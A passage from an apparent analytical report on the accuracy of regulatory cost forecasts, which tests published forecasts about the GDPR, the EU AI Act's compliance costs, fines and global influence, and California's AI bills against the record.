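| Forecast | €900 million | €100 million | €1,000 million |
| Actual cost | €720 million | €280 million | €1,000 million |
| Ratio of forecast to outcome | 1.25 each | 0.36 | 1.16 on average |

The agency overestimated nine rules out of ten, but its total was exactly right. The average ratio of forecast to actual cost is also above 1, but this isn't further evidence of bias. Ratios exaggerate overestimates because they have no upper limit when the actual cost is small, whereas an underestimate can never push a ratio below zero. Simpson gives a simpler example, in which a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. The best forecast of its average cost is 100, so the ratio will be either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33.

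Regulatory costs may well follow this uneven pattern. The total is the cost per firm multiplied by the number of firms, and occasionally both are high. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, roughly 60 percent of the totals are below the average.

Simpson then tested for bias by fitting a line through the forecast and actual costs of 18 rules. If forecasts are right on average, the line should have a slope of 1 and pass through zero. The estimated slope was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.08, and the line passed close to zero, so the data are compatible with no bias. This support is weak because the sample is small, only one of the 18 rules came from the EPA, and the forecasts that researchers can check may have been made more carefully than others. The published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns against treating the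 result as strong evidence that forecasts are unbiased. Simpson's main criticism is that forecasts are inaccurate, whether they tend to be too high or too low.

The argument doesn't excuse the forecasts that assumed the maximum fine for every breach. Those were too high by design, because the average fine can equal the maximum only if every fine is the maximum. The argument could in principle excuse some of the others, but each of them predicted a different quantity under a different law, so there is no total to check, as there is in the example.

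### What research on expert judgement adds

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the best-known long study of expert forecasting. From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts were overconfident, and specialists did little better in their own field than well-informed outsiders. Simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change or that the recent trend would continue, matched or beat most of the experts. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and those the media quoted most tended to be less accurate. Tetlock has since objected to the popular reading that experts are useless, because many of the questions were hard and looked years ahead.

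A prediction that a law will have no effect is wrong by the full size of the effect. A forecast with a ratio above 2 is wrong by more than that. Seven of the ten numerical forecasts have ratios above 2, so by this measure most of the forecasters would have done better to predict no effect.

A forecast of no change works less well for a new law than for an election or an exchange rate, because legislators pass laws to change things. Under the GDPR, UK fines reached about 12 times their 2016 level. NCC's forecast was too high by a factor of 6.6, so it was proportionally closer than a forecast of no change. A better baseline would have accounted for both how rarely the regulator issued fines and the much higher maximum fine.

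Later work has shown that people can learn to forecast better. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, which a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers won. Their volunteers gave probabilities for events that would usually happen or not within a year. The tournament used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

score = (probability given − outcome)²

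where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. Short training in probability, work in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. The best forecasters stayed good from year to year, and they revised their estimates often and in small steps.

None of the forecasts in the table came with a probability, so nobody can score the forecasters' confidence. The Canadian budget officer's estimate in effect gave Meta's departure a probability of 0, which would have earned a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. A forecaster who had put it at 40 percent would have scored 0.36 and also warned Parliament of the risk.

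### What carries over to forecasts about policy

The findings on overconfidence and simple baselines probably apply to regulatory forecasts too, since the table contains many examples of both problems. The tournament's methods should work for questions about a law that a visible event will settle by a known date, such as whether a court will uphold it, a company will leave, or a regulator will issue a large fine in the first two years. Carr's and Geist's forecasts were close to this kind.

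Forecasting tournaments help much less with predicting the effect of a law on prices, investment or growth. A tournament can score only forecasts of things people can observe, and the size of an effect depends on what would have happened without the law, which nobody can observe. Forecasters therefore never find out how accurate their estimates were, so they do not improve with practice.

Policy forecasts also differ from most tournament forecasts because they can change what they predict. Harrington and colleagues point out that a high cost estimate can prompt officials to look for a cheaper version of the rule. If they adopt one, the estimate turns out too high, even though it may have been right about the original proposal. A threat can work the same way, as Google's did in Canada. A testable policy forecast needs a separate version for each text legislators are considering and each way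 the main companies might respond, and only the version that matches events can be graded.

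## What the record implies for forecasts about AI regulation

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. The act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build their products on. Forecasts of the act's effects began appearing within months of the proposal, and several repeat mistakes that forecasters made about the GDPR.

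### The arithmetic behind €31 billion

The best-known forecast came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, the American think tank that reported a collapse in European venture capital after the GDPR. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (July 2021) predicted that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over the next five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) sensibly advised readers to look up who sits on a think tank's board before believing its reports, but in this case anyone can also check the calculation.

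Mueller took his numbers from a study that the Commission ordered from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated what the maker of a hypothetical average AI system, costing €170,000 to develop, would spend each year on five requirements. They allowed for 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, a fifth of an extra employee, €5,000 of security testing and €500 of data.

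| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277, or 17.2% of €170,000 |

They then multiplied this cost by the number of systems, which they got by dividing market forecasts of AI spending by €170,000. In their high-growth case, European spending rose from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025, or €182 billion over the five years:

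€182 billion × 17.2% = €31.3 billion

Mueller's total is the cost if every AI system in Europe had to meet every requirement, if no developer already met any of them, and if the duties had applied since January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the law. Renda and colleagues published this calculation as a step towards a much smaller figure, the €347 million to €726 million they expected European firms to spend in 2025 under a law that covered only high-risk systems.

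The predicted fall in investment seems to come from the same 17 percent. Tech Monitor gives the fall as €10.9 billion, which is also the compliance cost for 2025 in the Center's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. But a compliance cost does not necessarily reduce investment. A firm with a fixed budget that pays 17 percent more for each system would build about 15 percent fewer systems and spend as much as before. The forecasts of cost and investment also cannot both be fully right, because if investment did fall by a fifth, firms would have fewer systems to bring into line and the compliance bill would shrink from €31 billion to about €25 billion.

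### How many systems are high-risk

In September 2021, the researchers whose figures Mueller had used objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study had put at 10 percent of the total, and that many firms already do part of what the act requires, such as testing a system's accuracy.

Mueller defended the forecast to Tech Monitor by arguing that the sectors on the act's high-risk list make up as much as 35 percent of the European economy, and that regulators could lengthen the list. CEPS pointed out that the act covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, a system is high-risk only if it assesses students or decides who is admitted. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* quotes Mueller as saying that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed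 high risk".

The table gives the study's total cost for each year from 2021 to 2025, in billions of euros, and shows how much it depends on that fraction.

| Share of systems that are high-risk | Full 17% cost | After allowing for what firms already do | The same, with slower market growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 35% | 11.0 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
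| 100% | 31.3 | 24.2 | 10.4 |

Even with Mueller's own 35 percent, and with no allowance for existing practice, the total is €11 billion, about a third of the headline.

The allowance for existing practice rests on weaker evidence than CEPS's reply implies. Renda and colleagues ranked industries by how intensively they use data rather than surveying firms. They assumed that the best-prepared industry could avoid half of the cost and that the others would catch up over time, which brought the average saving to 36 percent by 2025. Mueller also reasonably asked why the law is needed if firms already do these things. A Commission official answered that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on companies' goodwill. Still, a forecast that the act will cost little because firms already comply implies that it will also change little at those firms.

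The dispute about small firms was closer to even. Mueller wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product if it had to set up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing and checking its products). CEPS replied that its study had given different numbers, €193,000 to €330,000 plus €71,400 a year. But the study itself gives a total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company of 100 employees starting from nothing. For 50 employees, the size Mueller was writing about, it gives €216,000 to €319,000, so Mueller's ceiling was about a quarter too high. These numbers rest largely on one expert's experience with medical devices at Philips. Of 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop, six thought them realistic.

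The figures stayed in use after the argument about them. In June 2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian 2025) still put the expected burden at "as much as" €400,000 and "as much as" 17 percent.

### The Commission's estimate and DIGITALEUROPE's

The Commission used the same study to estimate costs of €100 million to €500 million for 2025, plus about €100 million for checking that systems comply. It left out human oversight, because that cost falls on the customer who uses the system, and robustness, because a competent developer tests its product anyway. Without these two requirements, which were the most expensive, the cost was €10,780 per system. The Commission then reduced this by about a third to account for existing practice and assumed that 5 to 15 percent of systems would be high-risk. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s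 AI Act?*, noted these exclusions and criticised the Center for treating the study and the Commission's assessment as one document.

The Commission had done something similar in 2012, when it forecast savings from the GDPR by counting only some kinds of cost. A hospital that assigns staff to supervise an AI system pays for that supervision, however officials classify the cost.

Renda and colleagues probably underestimated some costs too. Experts at their workshop told them €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling that rate would raise the cost per system to about €53,000, or 31 percent of the development cost. They also chose to exclude outside lawyers and consultants, and Decarolis and Firullo later found in interviews that interpreting the law was the largest cost of the GDPR. But Renda and colleagues also assumed that an independent testing body would examine every high-risk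 system, which doubled their 2025 total to €1.45 billion. As *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) points out, the adopted act lets developers of some classes of high-risk system do the assessment themselves.

In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), director general of the digital industry's trade association DIGITALEUROPE, put the cost of complying with the AI Act higher, at €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues' upper estimate for 2025 is also €3.3 billion, but for the whole world. Their corresponding figure for the EU is €726 million. The association cites its own briefing as the source, so the match may be a coincidence, though a surprising one. Bonefeld-Dahl also repeated the claim that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20 percent, and the article's headline used the €31 billion figure about four and a half years after CEPS had disowned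 it.

### Five years that ended before the duties began

Renda and colleagues assumed the law would take effect in 2022. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the actual dates.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
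| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The last two dates are new. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply in August 2026 and those for products a year later, but the European standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the standards that companies would follow. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Members of the European Parliament approved the delay in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had only gained time.

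The five years in Mueller's forecast ended in July 2026, before any of the high-risk duties that account for the whole €31 billion had applied, so the forecast is wrong as published. If a generous reader counts the five years from when the duties start to apply, nobody can grade the forecast before December 2032.

Firms have already spent money on lawyers, training and sorting their products into risk categories because of the act. This spending is an effect of the law, but it is for preparation, so comparing it with a forecast of yearly compliance costs would make the forecast look worse than it may turn out to be. Firms will also have to redo some of the preparation. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) assessed 12 online tools that tell companies what the act requires, and ran six invented cases through eight of them.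 Most identified risk categories reasonably well, but they covered duties such as data governance and cybersecurity less well, and their advice often just restated the law. One tool reports more than 150,000 users a month, but using a free questionnaire costs a firm almost nothing, so that number is better evidence of worry than of spending.

Some firms may also respond by dropping a project or rearranging it. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose safety barriers kept stopping production at night because animals set them off. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but dropped it after reading the act's requirements. Bonefeld-Dahl, a lobbyist, chose this example, and nobody knows how typical it is, but an estimate based on hours of paperwork would include no cost for the abandoned project.

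Yew and colleagues expect companies to restructure products so that they fall outside the act or into a lighter category. A developer might have a person who rarely disagrees with the software make the final decision, then argue that the system has no autonomy. If that becomes common, the act will cost less than forecast and protect people less, as happened with the American coke oven standard, which many firms did not fully obey.

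Legislators also changed the text after forecasts were made. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, December 2021) predicted that the definition of AI in the draft EU AI Act would cover a wide range of ordinary software. The final definition covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and have some autonomy. The warning may have been fair about the draft and may even have helped to change it, but it was not a forecast about the law the EU adopted.

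The Commission forecast that a November 2025 package amending the AI Act, the GDPR, the cookie rules and the Data Act would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). It never measured whether its last such forecast, that the GDPR would save €2.3 billion a year, came true.

### Fines under the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act set a maximum fine of €30 million or 6 percent of turnover. The adopted act raised this to €35 million or 7 percent for banned practices. The maximum for general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 percent, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate these models and restrict their sale (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

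Oliver Wyman's 2017 calculation, applied to these percentages, gives a maximum fine of €6 billion under the 3 percent rule for a developer with a turnover of €200 billion. British Airways paid 4 percent of its maximum under the GDPR, and Apple and Meta paid a little over 1 percent of theirs under the Digital Markets Act. Those shares would give a fine of €60 million to €240 million. The fine could be higher, because Meta's record GDPR fine, which came five years after the GDPR began to apply, was more than a quarter of its maximum, based on its 2022 revenue of about $117 billion.

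Timing is easier to forecast. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules. The first fines under the Digital Markets Act came 13 months after its duties began. At a similar pace, the Commission would first fine a model developer in the autumn of 2027, if it finds a breach.

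The Digital Markets Act is a better guide than the GDPR to how the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models will work, because the Commission itself supervises a handful of very large companies under both Acts. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, so the GDPR's pattern of strict enforcement in some countries and lenient enforcement in others seems likely to return. Forecasters who expected lawsuits to fill the gaps can no longer count on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, because the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

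Nagrath (2026), in the ITIF article *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, warns that compliance costs and potential fines could deter American investment in AI and weaken the United States against China. Because many things influence that investment, the forecast can't be tested without an estimate of the drop and a baseline to compare it with. The argument about fines is the weakest part, because a company deciding whether to build a model should consider the fine it expects, which is probably a few percent of the maximum.

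### Models that companies keep out of Europe

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it still operates there. His first statement was both a conditional forecast and a move in a negotiation, like Google's threat to remove Canadian news links.

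Actual withdrawals have been smaller. Tao and colleagues cite Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in the EU, which the company blamed on regulatory uncertainty. It is hard to tell how much AI regulation contributed, because the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act also applied to the company.

As with Canadian news, whether a company leaves depends on how much it would lose by leaving. A developer that delays one model in Europe for a few months loses some sales and can reverse the decision at any time, whereas one that left would give up the whole EU market to its competitors. Forecasts of delayed products therefore deserve more trust than forecasts that developers will leave. Forecasts of delays are also easy to score by comparing release dates in the EU and the United States.

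### Whether other countries copy the act

European officials expected the AI Act to set a global standard, and the European Commission still says on its *AI Act* page that the act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published in 2022, predicted worldwide consequences but only a limited "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread because companies and governments elsewhere find it easier to adopt them.

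The Brookings forecast covers both the AI Act's legal reach and how far other countries will copy it. The reach is wide, since the act binds any provider whose systems reach users in the EU, and *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) offers a framework to help organisations in four African countries prepare for it. There is less sign of copying. South Africa, for instance, has a 2024 policy framework on AI and a data protection act, but neither is a version of the AI Act. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024, but with far lower fines. The forecast looks right so far, though the act became law only two years ago, and countries that imitated the GDPR took longer than that to do so.

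The officials based their optimism on a single precedent, the GDPR, much as the Canadian estimates relied on Australia's experience. Data protection laws were already common before the GDPR applied, so many governments only had to update one, but few had an AI law to update. The EU's delay also gives other governments a reason to wait.

### Forecasts about American rules

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to keep the ability to shut those models down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI wrote that month that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, while its competitor Anthropic thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom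 vetoed the bill in September, so neither forecast can be tested.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and each violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so any harm to start-ups would have to be indirect, for instance if investors took the law as a sign of stricter ones to come. The law took effect in January 2026. McCune did not say how large the effect would be or when it would appear, but economists could test its direction as they did for the GDPR, by comparing funding for young AI firms inside and outside California.

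Few people had forecast the arrangements of 2026 that give the US government access to leading models before their release. Forecasters mostly write about bills, because a bill has a text to analyse and a vote to influence, but an administration can act without either. Any scorecard of published predictions, such as the 33 in the previous section, leaves out failures of this kind because there is no prediction to grade.

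### How much to discount each forecast

The corrections below come from the errors that recurred under the older laws. They are rough.

| Forecast | Main error | Suggested correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller, 2021: €31 billion over five years | Counts every system, and assumes the law applies at once | Divide by 7 to 13 and start the clock in December 2027 |
| Mueller, repeated by Bonefeld-Dahl: AI investment down 20% | Treats a cost as a fall in investment | Ignore the number |
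| DIGITALEUROPE: €3.3 billion a year | Matches a global figure | Divide by 2 to 5 |
| Commission, 2021: €200 million to €600 million in 2025 | Leaves out the costliest duties | Multiply by 2 to 3 |
| Commission, 2025: €5 billion saved by 2029 | Counts on laws that may change | Give it no weight until someone measures the savings |
| Any total built on 3% or 7% of turnover | Uses the maximum as the expected fine | Divide by 4 to 100 for one large fine, and by more for a total across all firms |
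| Developers will leave Europe | Takes a threat at its word | Expect delayed products |
| Other countries will copy the act | Relies on one precedent | Expect partial copies |
| McCune, 2025: SB 53 will squeeze out start-ups | Main duties fall on large firms | Give it little weight without funding data |

The divisors for the two industry cost forecasts come from the study. Dividing by 13 or 5 gives its estimate for high-risk systems alone, and dividing by 7 or 2 gives its estimate with independent testing included. After these corrections, the three cost forecasts all fall between about €0.4 billion and €1.8 billion a year at the market size expected for 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three probably depend on the same €29,277 figure, and an error in it would affect them all.

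### The case that AI is different

A supporter of strict AI rules could accept every correction in the table and still say that the older record is a poor guide to AI. AI changes faster than telephone networks or cookie banners did, a few companies build the most capable models, and the harms that worry people most have never happened. On this view, it hardly matters that economists exaggerated the cost of the GDPR, because underestimating the danger of AI would be a worse mistake.

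The argument about speed has good support. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one later, so the 2021 cost forecasts missed the first part of the act under which the Commission can fine the leading developers. Renda and colleagues did warn that they could not predict whether businesses would build their own systems or rely on models that others had trained. Their method implied about 390,000 AI systems in the EU in 2025, at €170,000 each. Bonefeld-Dahl describes one carmaker whose employees create 300 small AI applications a week, or about 15,600 a year, which would be 4 percent of that total. The carmaker did not spend €170,000 on each application. The estimates of the number of systems and the cost of each may both be wrong by a large factor, possibly in opposite directions.

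AI's rapid development does not excuse the most common forecasting errors. Treating the maximum fine as the likely one, or a draft as the final law, would lead to wrong forecasts about a slower technology too.

Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so forecasts about those models should name the companies and give each possible response a probability. An estimate of the typical cost is useful when millions of firms respond to a law, because their individual choices partly average out. But when only five or six companies matter, one company's decision can make a forecast of the total effect wrong, as Meta's news block in Canada showed. The high-risk duties will fall on thousands of hospitals, banks, employers and software suppliers, much as the GDPR did, so the record of earlier forecasts should be a fairly good guide to their effects.

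The argument about unprecedented harm is the strongest of the three, and the record can neither confirm nor refute it. The record consists almost entirely of forecasts about costs, fines and behaviour, which don't show how often people underestimate a new danger. Carr could fairly say "None of it happened" about internet providers charging people to reach websites, because providers could have started doing so within months. But a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 90 percent chance of not happening in ten years, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the warnings were wrong.

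This argument gives a reason to worry about the danger, but a law is worth its cost only if it also reduces that danger. Predicting whether it will means forecasting behaviour, which is the kind of forecast the older record covers. Firms may comply on paper, move a product into a lighter category or keep their most capable model for internal use, where a rule covering only products on sale would not apply. In Morgenstern's environmental case studies, officials overestimated what rules would achieve more often than they underestimated it.

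People who warn of unprecedented harm can also make forecasts that others can check sooner. They could say how many serious incidents developers will report to California by the end of 2027, what share of models will fail a stated safety test, or how often the AI Office will find a risk that the developer missed. The results would show whether the forecaster understands the systems and the companies better than the economists of 2013 understood the GDPR, though not how likely a catastrophe is.
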